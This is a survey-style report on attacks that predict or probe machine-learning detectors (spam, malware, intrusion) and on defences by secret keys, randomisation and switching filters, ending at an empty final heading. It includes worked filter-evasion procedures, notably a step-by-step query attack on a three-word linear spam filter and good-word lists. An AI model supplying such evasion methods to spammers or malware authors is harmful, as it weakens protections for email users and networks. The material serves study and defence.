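# Attacks that predict a machine learner's behaviour, and defences by secret keys and randomness

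## What it means to predict a learner

A machine learning program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors commonly work this way. All of them have opponents, and an opponent who can work out which rule the program will learn can plan attacks that the rule will miss.

Suppose a company protects its network with an intrusion detector whose code and training examples are public. An attacker downloads both, trains a copy of the detector and tests a planned break-in on it. The copy raises an alarm, so the attacker reorders some commands, pads the traffic with harmless requests and keeps trying until the copy raises no alarm. The attacker then uses the successful version on the company's network, and the company has seen none of the failed attempts. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson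 and colleagues, 2006) points out that the attack is even easier if many organisations run a detector with one shared, public set of rules, because the attacker can skip the training and test break-ins on any copy.

### Training, models, seeds and queries

The learner is the procedure that turns training data into a rule, together with its settings, and the model is that rule. For a simple spam filter, the training data might be ten thousand old emails, each labelled spam or not spam. The learner counts how often each word occurs in the spam and in the other emails, and gives the word a score. The model is the resulting list of scores plus a threshold. It handles a new email by combining the scores of the email's words and comparing the result with the threshold, and it stays the same until someone trains it again.

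A query is an input that someone submits to a model to see its output. Querying is often easy. For example, a spammer can open an account with a public email service and send test messages to it, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) noted in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*.

Many learners also use random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples or to set the initial weights of a neural network. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts step by step. Programs normally generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from one starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers.

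The seed affects how closely the home-trained copy can match the original. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, held that an attacker who knows the algorithm, the data and the features (the properties of an input that the learner uses, such as which words an email contains) can construct the trained model exactly. This is true of a word-counting filter, because its training involves no chance. Neural networks are harder to copy exactly. In one experiment that *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites, an attacker with all the training data and settings got a copy that matched the original on at most 93.4 per cent of inputs.

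### Where prediction sits among the attacks

The 2006 paper also sorted attacks on learners along three axes, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated with examples from spam. The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the trained model for weaknesses. The second is the kind of damage. Integrity attacks cause misses, such as spam that reaches the inbox, while availability attacks cause disruption, usually by making a filter block good mail until its owner switches it off. The third is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks, which must succeed with one particular message, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any message will do.

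| | Misses (integrity) | Disruption (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Influences training (causative) | Send harmless emails that reuse the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam in | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Only explores (exploratory) | Misspell or reword a spam until the filter passes it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam run, so that bounces and complaints flood the victim's inbox |

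Each of these can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes.

Prediction attacks are exploratory, and most aim to cause misses. The attacker at home never touches the company's training data and usually has one particular break-in in mind. The scheme fits less well when the attacker wants the copy itself. Huang and colleagues later added privacy as a further kind of damage, for attacks that use a model's responses to infer confidential information, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists model extraction under privacy. Prediction can also help a causative attack, because anyone who plans to plant false examples would like to know what model those examples will produce.

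In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues also wrote the exploratory attack as a game. The defender first commits to a learner, and the attacker then picks a method for producing inputs. After training, the attacker applies the method using whatever information about the data and the model is available, and the defender is penalised for each error on the resulting inputs. The game does not specify how much information the attacker has. The order of moves favours the attacker, who may find damaging errors without a single query, given enough prior knowledge of the data and the learner.

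### What the attacker sees

This report divides an attacker's access into four levels, from weakest to strongest. At every level, the attacker knows how the learner works, except for any secret key.

1. Training inputs without labels. The attacker taps some of the traffic on which a detector will train, but cannot tell which connections the defender marked as break-ins.
2. Training inputs with labels. The attacker also has the right answers and can train a model from them.
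3. Inputs with the model's outputs. An eavesdropper watches other people's traffic and sees which connections set off an alarm.
4. Outputs on chosen inputs. The attacker sends traffic made for the purpose and checks whether the alarm goes off.

An attacker who chooses the inputs is a querying attacker. All the others are passive observers.

A label is the correct answer, while an output is the model's answer, which may be wrong. An evader is looking for the wrong outputs. Someone who has only labelled data must infer the model's mistakes by imitating its training, while someone who sees the outputs can observe mistakes directly, if any appear in the traffic.

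These levels rank access to the system but leave out background knowledge, and attackers rarely have none. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) dispute the claim that some attacks need no knowledge. They point out that anyone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows it learned from pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures. Keeping training data secret may therefore give a defender only limited protection. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the gain from such secrecy was unclear. Huang and colleagues thought it more reasonable to rely on secret data than on a secret algorithm, since many organisations protect user data anyway, but they added that a spammer knows part of a filter's data because the spammer sent it.

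### What the attacker wants

Evasion is the most modest goal. The attacker needs one useful input that the model misclassifies in the attacker's favour, such as a working break-in that the detector labels as normal.

Model disclosure is harder. Here the attacker wants a second model *h* that gives the same output as the target *f* on nearly all of a set *T* of relevant inputs. Let *g*(*a*, *b*) be 0 when two outputs are the same and 1 when they differ. The attacker has achieved disclosure when

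$$\sum_{x \in T} g(f(x), h(x)) < \varepsilon\,|T|$$

where |*T*| is the number of inputs in *T* and ε is a small tolerance. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, the two models may differ on at most 99 of them. Their agreement, the share of inputs on which the outputs match, is then above 99 per cent.

The most demanding goal is key recovery: finding the secret value that shaped the training or the predictions.

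High agreement can mean very little if *T* is badly chosen. Suppose that one connection in a hundred is a break-in and that the detector catches every one without a false alarm. A "copy" that never raises an alarm agrees with this detector on 99 per cent of connections but is useless to an attacker. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note that an attacker preparing an evasion cares about agreement on altered inputs, which everyday data may not contain. They also distinguish agreement from accuracy, since a copy with high agreement reproduces the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

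An attacker cannot recover the exact internal numbers of a typical neural network from its outputs alone, because many different sets of numbers produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling everything that goes into one unit and halving what comes out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. An attacker can at best obtain a model that behaves identically, and in the worst case even that is infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find by trial. If each feature can take 256 values, copying a network two layers deep and twelve units wide can require on the order of 256⁴ queries, about four billion.

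Disclosure usually allows evasion, but guarantees it only if the copy passes more break-ins as normal than the number of inputs on which it may differ from the target. Suppose the copy passes 300 of the break-ins in *T* and differs from the target on at most 99 inputs. Then at least 201 of those break-ins also get past the target. If the copy had passed only 50, there would be no guarantee, because all 50 could be among the inputs on which the two differ. Evasion does not imply disclosure, because a single successful evasion reveals hardly anything about the rest of the model.

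Key recovery leads to disclosure if the attacker can also rerun the training. This requires the data, enough computing power and a learner whose only randomness comes from the key. A learner that draws additional random numbers may produce a different model from the same key. Disclosure is also possible without the key. When examples are plentiful and the task is easy, every sensible learner ends up with nearly the same model, so an attacker who trains with the wrong key, or with none, will still closely match the target.

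### Substitutes, transfer and the price of evasion

An attacker who cannot rerun the real training can train a similar model, called a substitute, and prepare inputs against it. An input transfers if it works on the substitute and then also works on the target. In "Bayes vs. Bayes", an early case that John Graham-Cumming presented at a spam conference in 2004, the attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the first, then searches the second for words that get spam past the first. Substitutes do not need such feedback. NIST lists several projects that trained groups of them without explicitly querying the target. One explanation it mentions for transfer is that different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes. It also records that researchers got past ProofPoint's email protection with the help of a "shadow" model. More inputs transfer from a closer copy, according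 to Jagielski and colleagues, but a rough copy can be enough.

An attacker can also evade a detector without building a copy of it. Nelson and colleagues proved this for models that divide the inputs into two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The attacker starts with the ideal attack, which the detector flags, and one harmless input, which the detector passes. The attacker then looks for an input that the detector passes and whose distance from the ideal attack, for example the total change to a spam message, is within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible.

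The search keeps two bounds on that lowest cost. At the upper bound, some known input passes, and up to the lower bound, the detector flags everything. Each step tests a cost in between and moves one of the bounds. If the upper bound starts at 1,000 times the lower, seven steps bring the two within 10 per cent of each other. A step can take many queries, because the attacker has to try many directions. When cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, the total number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas mapping the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many. The search needs fewer queries because the attacker needs only one good input, and the model may remain unknown nearly everywhere else.

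Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the proof, warned that evading a filter in practice can be harder or easier than the proof suggests. A real spammer has to send emails and cannot submit arbitrary combinations of feature values, and with hundreds of thousands of word features even a polynomial number of queries may be too many. But the spammer also does not need to find close to the smallest change that gets a message through, and can stop at the first one that is small enough. According to NIST, recent methods that rely on queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

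### Obscurity, keys and fresh randomness

A defender who wants to prevent prediction has to keep something secret, and cryptographers have long had advice on what to choose. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble, and another was that keys must be easy to change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should assume everything else is public. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them, and its owner should be able to replace them easily.

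Defenders go against this advice when they hide their method (the algorithm, the features or the settings) from the attacker. If the method leaks, they have to invent another. Barreno and colleagues assumed in 2006 that the algorithm was common knowledge, though they allowed that secret features might be realistic for a system with few installations. Huang and colleagues were more doubtful, because many features are standard for their task and an attacker may be able to approximate the special ones with simpler ones.

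In keyed learning, the procedure is public, and a secret key fixes choices such as features, examples and settings. If the key leaks, the defender draws a new one and trains again. The key needs many possible values. A key that only switched ten features on or off would have 1,024, and an attacker could train a model for each.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because every key of a learner has to produce a good model, and good models for the same task tend to resemble one another, whereas the wrong key to a cipher turns the message into gibberish. Huang and colleagues raised this problem for secret random starting values, many of which may lead to the same model, and they knew of no strong guarantee from such secrets. A keyed model also gives the same output for the same input between trainings, so an attacker can study its behaviour through queries without learning the key.

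In randomised prediction, the model assigns each input a probability of an alarm and the system draws a fresh random number to decide whether to raise one, so the same email may be blocked on Monday and pass on Tuesday. Barreno and colleagues thought in 2010 that this would suit only a few situations. In their view, an attacker can in principle still get the same information with more work, and the randomness may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

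If a randomised detector flags an input half the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times can estimate the alarm rate with a standard error of five percentage points. An attacker who can tolerate a few failures may skip the estimate and resend the same break-in. If a program generates the random numbers, the defence also depends on keeping the seed secret, because an attacker who has the seed can compute every draw in advance.

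## A guessing game against a learner whose next move can be computed

In one simple game, we can calculate exactly how much a learner gains from drawing fresh random numbers. In each of *T* rounds, the learner guesses a bit, 0 or 1, and the attacker then reveals the true bit. The learner can retrain on all the earlier bits before each guess. The attacker wants the learner to make as many wrong guesses as possible.

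A deterministic learner always makes the same guess after the same past bits. An opponent who knows the learner can run a copy of it on the bits so far, read off its next guess and set the next bit to the opposite. The learner is then wrong in all *T* rounds, however sophisticated it is.

Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would do much better on the same bits. Exactly one of these two rules is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to *T*, and the better rule is wrong in at most *T*/2 rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the same argument for any number of possible actions. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) credits Cover with showing in 1965 that learners in this kind of game have to randomise.

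The learner's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule in hindsight. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995) judged bit-guessing algorithms by this gap because it requires no assumption about where the bits come from. A no-regret learner's expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. A deterministic learner facing this opponent always has a regret of at least one half per round.

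### Hedge

A learner that flipped a fair coin for every guess would expect only *T*/2 mistakes, whatever the opponent did. But it would learn nothing, so it would be wrong half the time even if the bit were 1 in every round. Hedge, which goes back to work by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire in the 1990s, both randomises and learns. It bases its guesses on those of *N* experts, where an expert is any rule that makes a guess in each round.

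1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make the guess that this expert recommends.
3. When the true bit appears, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e<sup>−η</sup>, and go back to step 2.

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how strongly each mistake counts. In the guessing game the experts are the two constant rules. If *L*<sub>i</sub> is the number of mistakes that expert *i* makes over the whole game, the learner's expected number of mistakes *M* satisfies

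$$M \le \min_i L_i + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Lugosi's *Online learning with structured experts* proves this by tracking the sum of all the weights. The sum starts at *N* and ends no lower than the final weight of the best expert, e<sup>−ηL*</sup>, where *L*\* is that expert's number of mistakes. A round in which the learner errs with probability *q* multiplies the sum by 1 − *q* + *q*e<sup>−η</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ηq + η²/8</sup>. Multiplying these factors over all rounds gives e<sup>−ηL*</sup> ≤ *N*e<sup>−ηM + η²T/8</sup>, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

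A small η makes the second term of the bound large, because the learner is slow to find the good expert, while a large η makes the third term large, because the learner overreacts to each bit. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which limits the regret to

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With *T* = 10,000 and *N* = 2, η is about 0.0235, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by 2.3 per cent. The regret is at most 59. Since the better constant rule is wrong at most 5,000 times, Hedge makes at most about 5,059 mistakes on average, compared with 10,000 for the deterministic learner. If the bit is 1 in every round, Hedge makes at most 59 mistakes on average.

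This choice of η requires knowing *T* in advance. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that a learner can instead lower η over the rounds, though this roughly doubles the bound on the regret.

No other algorithm can do much better. Lugosi argues this by supposing that the opponent flips fair coins. Every learner then makes 5,000 mistakes on average, but whichever of the two constant rules turns out better makes only about 4,960 on average, so no learner can guarantee a regret below about 40.

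### What the opponent may know

The guarantee for Hedge holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the learning rate, all past bits and guesses, and the exact probabilities for the coming guess. Only the current random draw has to stay hidden until the opponent has chosen the bit. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its model. An opponent who learns the draw before choosing the bit can again force 10,000 mistakes. So can an opponent who predicts the learner's random number generator, because the learner is then deterministic again.

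An opponent who can see Hedge's probabilities can cause slightly more mistakes than one who flips coins, by always picking the bit that Hedge is less likely to guess. In the first round both guesses are equally likely, and the opponent picks 1, say. Hedge now guesses 1 with probability 50.6 per cent, so the opponent picks 0, which makes the probabilities equal again. Alternating like this for 10,000 rounds causes about 5,029 expected mistakes, 29 more than flipping coins would.

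Opponents also differ in when they choose the bits. An oblivious opponent writes down all the bits before the first round, possibly with full knowledge of the algorithm. An adaptive opponent chooses each bit after seeing the learner's earlier guesses. Against a deterministic learner both are equally dangerous, because an oblivious opponent who knows the algorithm can simulate the whole game in advance and write down the bits that make the learner lose.

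Whether an opponent chooses its bits in advance or adapts to the learner's guesses can matter when the learner is randomised. Hartline describes a learner that gives each action a random head start before the first round, then always picks the action with the highest total. This works against bits chosen in advance, but an adaptive opponent may be able to work out the head starts from the guesses. To keep the same guarantee, the learner has to draw new head starts every round. Hedge already makes a fresh random draw each round, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses it against adaptive opponents too.

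Regret is harder to interpret when the opponent adapts. It compares the learner with a rule such as "always guess 1" on the bits that occurred. But if the learner had guessed 1 every time, the opponent would have noticed and set the bits to 0. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this case.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the other rule. They proved that no learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than *T* against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, the opponent might lower the payoff in every later round because of the learner's first move, which the learner cannot take back. If the opponent reacts only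 to a bounded number of recent moves, some algorithms can guarantee slower growth.

### Steering a learner through its probabilities

Anyone who knows the Hedge algorithm and the past rounds can compute the probabilities of its next move, though not the random draw itself. An opponent can gain a lot from this in games where its gain is not simply the learner's loss.

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose bids come from a learning algorithm. They assumed the algorithm is mean-based: it almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Hedge and many other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The setting is plausible, since earlier work by Nekipelov and colleagues had found that advertisers' behaviour on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

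In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who posts the best fixed price earns 1/4 per round, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 6,000 rounds and charges 1 for the rest. For each value, the buyer's algorithm keeps a separate tally of the net gain from buying. When the item is worth 1/2, each purchase gains 1/2 in the free rounds and loses 1/2 afterwards, so the tally stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 1/4, the tally reaches zero after 2,000 rounds at the price of 1, and the buyer stops. The seller earns 2,000 in those rounds and another 2,000 in the final 4,000, when the buyer still purchases half the time, for a total of 4,000. With a more elaborate scheme, the seller can take nearly the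 whole 6,000 that the items are worth to the buyer.

This seller is an oblivious opponent, who sets every price before the first round and never needs to know an individual bid, so hiding the random draws does not help the buyer.

Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who keeps paying double has no way of knowing whether the high prices are a new norm or an anomaly. They also constructed a better algorithm, which keeps regret low relative to both the fixed bids and the way the buyer would have bid with a lower value for the item. Against this algorithm, no scheme earns appreciably more than the best fixed price.

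*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis from auctions to general games. The table below is the paper's main example, with a small variable set to 0.1. The opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
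| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The natural benchmark is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the opponent can earn by announcing a fixed mix of rows and letting the learner give its best reply. Here it is 0. If the mix contains more than half Bottom, the learner replies with Mid and the opponent loses 2 per round. Otherwise, the opponent averages at most 0 whichever column the learner plays.

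Suppose the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. For simplicity, assume that the learner always takes the column with the highest total so far. After the first half, the totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Mid and 0 for Right, and the learner has been playing Left. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so its total falls to 0 after 500 more rounds and the learner switches to Right. Mid gains 1 per round, but from −5,000 it catches up only at the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for 4,500 rounds, and the opponent gains 2 in each.

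The opponent earns 9,000 in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. Hedge moves its probabilities gradually, so the opponent gains somewhat less against it, but the gain still grows in proportion to *T*. The learner's total payoff is 0, and by the ordinary measure it has no regret, because no single column would have done better over the whole game (Left would have scored −4,500, and Mid and Right 0).

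Deng and colleagues also identified games in which such steering cannot work. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has only two actions, the opponent's average advantage per round over the Stackelberg value shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The guessing game meets both conditions.

### Swap regret

The learner in the table does badly because it evaluates Mid using 5,000 old rounds. Swap regret is a stricter measure that detects this. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds where it chose that action with what some other fixed action would have earned in the same rounds. The opponent always played Bottom in the 4,500 rounds where the learner played Right, so Mid would have earned 4,500 more. The learner's swap regret is therefore 4,500, although its ordinary regret is zero.

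A learner with no swap regret, meaning that its swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, would move on to Mid soon after switching to Right, and the opponent would start losing 2 per round. Deng and colleagues proved that in every game of this kind, the opponent of such a learner can earn at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero. This is because each action the learner uses must be close to the best reply to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner uses it. In each of these sets of rounds, the opponent therefore earns about what a fixed mix could earn.

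An ordinary algorithm such as Hedge is enough to build one. Hartline explains a construction by Blum and Mansour that runs one copy of Hedge for each of the *k* available actions. Each copy proposes probabilities for all the actions. The learner then chooses probabilities **p** such that drawing a copy according to **p**, and then an action from that copy's proposal, gives each action exactly its probability in **p**. Each copy receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability of its own action, so it learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner favours that action.

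The guarantee on swap regret is weaker than Hedge's guarantee on ordinary regret by a factor of about √*k*, and it can take a long time to protect the learner. Hartline gives a game in which a remaining regret of *r* per round lets the opponent gain *r*/ε per round, where ε can be arbitrarily small. If *r* and ε are both 0.01, the opponent gains one unit per round.

### Noise, computation and several learners at once

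An opponent can make a small profit even in games of pure conflict. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's record. The goalkeeper's regret caps the kicker's profit, but a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's update rule can alternate sides and gain on the order of √*T* from the goalkeeper's adjustments. The 29 extra mistakes in the guessing game arise in the same way.

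They asked whether noise in the learner's record of past payoffs would prevent this, and found that it generally does not. If the noise has zero mean and finite variance, and the learning rate falls in the usual way, the gain can stay on the order of √*T* even though the opponent never sees the noise. This requires some conditions on the game and the learner, such as that the learner's average response leaves the opponent a profitable reply.

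In 2025 Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman showed that finding the best possible scheme against Hedge is computationally hard in general games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee coming within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of moves in every game. This gives a learner little protection, because it concerns the best scheme in the hardest games, and the opponent in the table above needed only to switch rows once. In zero-sum games, an opponent can compute the learner's current probabilities, play the best reply in each round, and fall short of the optimum by no more than the learner's regret bound.

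Low swap regret can also fail as a defence when several learners face one opponent. Collina and colleagues consider sellers whose pricing algorithms all deal with the owner of an online marketplace. Even if each algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may still profit from manipulating them jointly. The sellers could avoid this by sharing secret random numbers, which would let them act as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues found algorithms that protect all the sellers without shared randomness, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can provide the same protection in all games.

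## Spam and malware filters that are probed, and filters that switch at random

The opponent in the guessing game knew the learner's algorithm and every bit it had trained on. Spammers usually don't know which emails a filter trained on or what scores it gives to words, but they can send it test messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much spammers can achieve with test messages alone.

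They called the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. A classifier is any model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The spammer's goal is to evade the filter with little change to the message, not to copy the filter as the name might suggest. Nelson and colleagues later solved the same problem for classifiers in which one class forms a convex region. In both versions, the spammer starts with an ideal spam that the filter blocks and a harmless email that it passes.

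The ideal spam makes the best sales pitch. Every change makes it less effective, and some changes hurt more than others. Deleting the product's name, for example, costs more than deleting most other words. If the ideal spam contains an amount *s*<sub>i</sub> of feature *i*, and each unit of change in that feature costs *c*<sub>i</sub>, then a message *x* costs

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_i c_i\,|x_i - s_i|$$

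The attacker has to get within a fixed factor of the lowest possible cost, using only a polynomial number of queries.

Some filters make this impossible. If a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the attacker's harmless email is one of them, the attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Lowd and Meek therefore concentrated on linear filters, which add up a score for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular spam filter at the time, is linear.

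### A three-word filter

In this example, a linear filter measures how often three words occur per hundred words of a message and blocks every message with a total above 3. The attacker knows everything in this table except the scores, and does not know the threshold.

| Word | Score per unit | Ideal spam | Harmless email | Cost per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
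| free | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| meeting | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The ideal spam has a total of 14 and the harmless email a total of −1. The attack has four steps.

1. Find a word that matters. The attacker turns the ideal spam into the harmless email one word at a time. Raising "meeting" to 1 lowers the total to 10, and then lowering "pills" to 1 brings it to 4, so the filter still blocks the message. Lowering "free" from 6 to 1 gets it through.
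2. Find the threshold along that word. By repeatedly halving the interval between 1 and 6, the attacker finds that the filter blocks the message once "free" rises above 5.
3. Compare the other words with it. The attacker sets "free" to 4, which leaves the message exactly one unit of "free" below the threshold. Adding half a unit of "pills" instead also reaches the threshold, so "pills" counts twice as much as "free". Removing a quarter of a unit of "meeting" does the same, so "meeting" counts four times as much, in the opposite direction.
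4. Change only the word that gives the best value. For each unit of cost, "pills" moves the total by 0.5, "free" by 1 and "meeting" by 2. The attacker goes back to the ideal spam and adds "meeting". Amounts of 1 and 2 fail, 4 and 3 pass, 2.5 fails and 2.75 passes, at a cost of 5.5.

Each search for the threshold along a single feature, called a line search, needs few queries because the attacker doubles the change until the filter's decision flips, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. Changing one word is enough because changing any other word would move the total less per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any linear filter with continuous features, this method finds a passing message within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, however small ε is. The attacker has also learned all the scores relative to one another, which amounts to model disclosure.

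### Words that are either present or absent

Many filters record only whether a word occurs in a message. An attacker cannot change such a feature by a fraction, so line searches no longer work. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP.

If every added or removed word counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that passes the filter with few changes to the ideal spam. The attacker starts from the harmless email, treating it as the ideal spam with many changes. The attacker then undoes any change the message can pass without, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. When neither move works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the passing message with the fewest. If some other passing message had fewer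 than half as many, its most useful change would help more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

The search can stop short of the optimum. Suppose the ideal spam is 6 points over the threshold, and the attacker has a version that passes with three added words worth 2 points each. Two words worth 3 points each would also be enough. But replacing two of the current words with one 3-point word leaves the message a point over the threshold, so the attacker keeps the three words.

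### Probing filters trained on real mail

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The maximum entropy filter sets its scores to separate the two classes as well as possible. Each filter used almost 290,000 yes/no features, and the simulated attacker could change about 23,000 of them, all ordinary English words.

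Attacks on the naive Bayes filter changed a median of 23 words and took a median of 261,000 queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, the medians were 10 words and 119,000 queries. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the median queries to 25,000 and 10,000, while the median number of changed words rose only to 34 and 12. No message had more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, although one run took about 6.5 million queries. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the decision.

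Tens of thousands of test emails are a lot to send to disguise one spam. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek instead looked for lists of "good" words that a spammer can add to any message.

A spammer can find such words by imitating the filter's training. The spammer ranks words by how much more often they occur in public text, such as news articles, than in spam, which is close to how a naive Bayes learner computes its scores. With public text alone, 112 added words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, presumably because spammers already used them so often.

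An attacker who can query the filter can do better. The attacker first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time and keeps the words that get it through. With more queries, the attacker can also find which of these words have the largest effect. The table lists how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of queries in brackets.

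| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail but was easier to evade by querying it with test emails, because it gave some words very large scores. How many test emails are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 was reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

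Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. The best good words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87 per cent for naive Bayes and by 99.9 per cent for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters again blocked about as much as before. The test did not include a spammer who probes the retrained filter for new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" retraining is faster than such probing.

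They also considered a filter that gives inconsistent answers. This would defeat their own algorithms, but an attacker could average out the errors by sending more test messages. Making the filter less consistent near its threshold might even help the attacker by revealing which messages are close to the threshold.

### Filters that switch

In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a talk at the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Klein pointed out that an attacker who tests malware on a copy of the detector can be confident that the model has not changed since the copy was made and that all the targets have the same one. A detector that varies would remove both advantages. Klein said that few vendors had tried this, because of the logistics, the cost and the perceived risk.

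Researchers had been proposing such detectors for some years. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version by Biggio and colleagues from 2008. It combined the outputs of many models, weighting them at each iteration in one of 100 ways, picked at random. This made evasion harder in simulated attacks on a public collection of spam.

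Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, started from the idea that a defender wants both to anticipate the attacker and to be hard to anticipate. *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (Colbaugh, Glass and Zage, 2013) tracked the five most significant features in each of six collections of spam, phishing and malware. In 28 of the 30 cases, attackers had moved the feature towards its value in harmless examples.

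Their predictive defence exploits this regularity. Training simulates an attacker who shifts the inputs in the most damaging way, with a penalty on large shifts. It selects the scores that do best after the shift. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, reported that this defence needed much less retraining than standard defences and worked against completely new attacks.

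Their "moving target" defence is meant to make the filter itself hard to predict. The defender randomly divides the features into *K* groups, trains a separate filter on each group, and uses a schedule to decide which filter is active at any time. If one filter looks at the words "pills" and "meeting" and another at "free" and "invoice", adding "meeting" to a spam helps only while the first filter is active. (A later section covers a system in which a secret key chooses the features.)

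Colbaugh and colleagues proved that switching between filters uniformly at random is optimal for the defender if the attacker adapts well or if all the filters are equally good, and nearly optimal if these conditions hold only approximately. In case studies on spam and malware in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2013), the switching filter outperformed standard fixed filters against attackers who adapted.

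### How much a coin flip can gain

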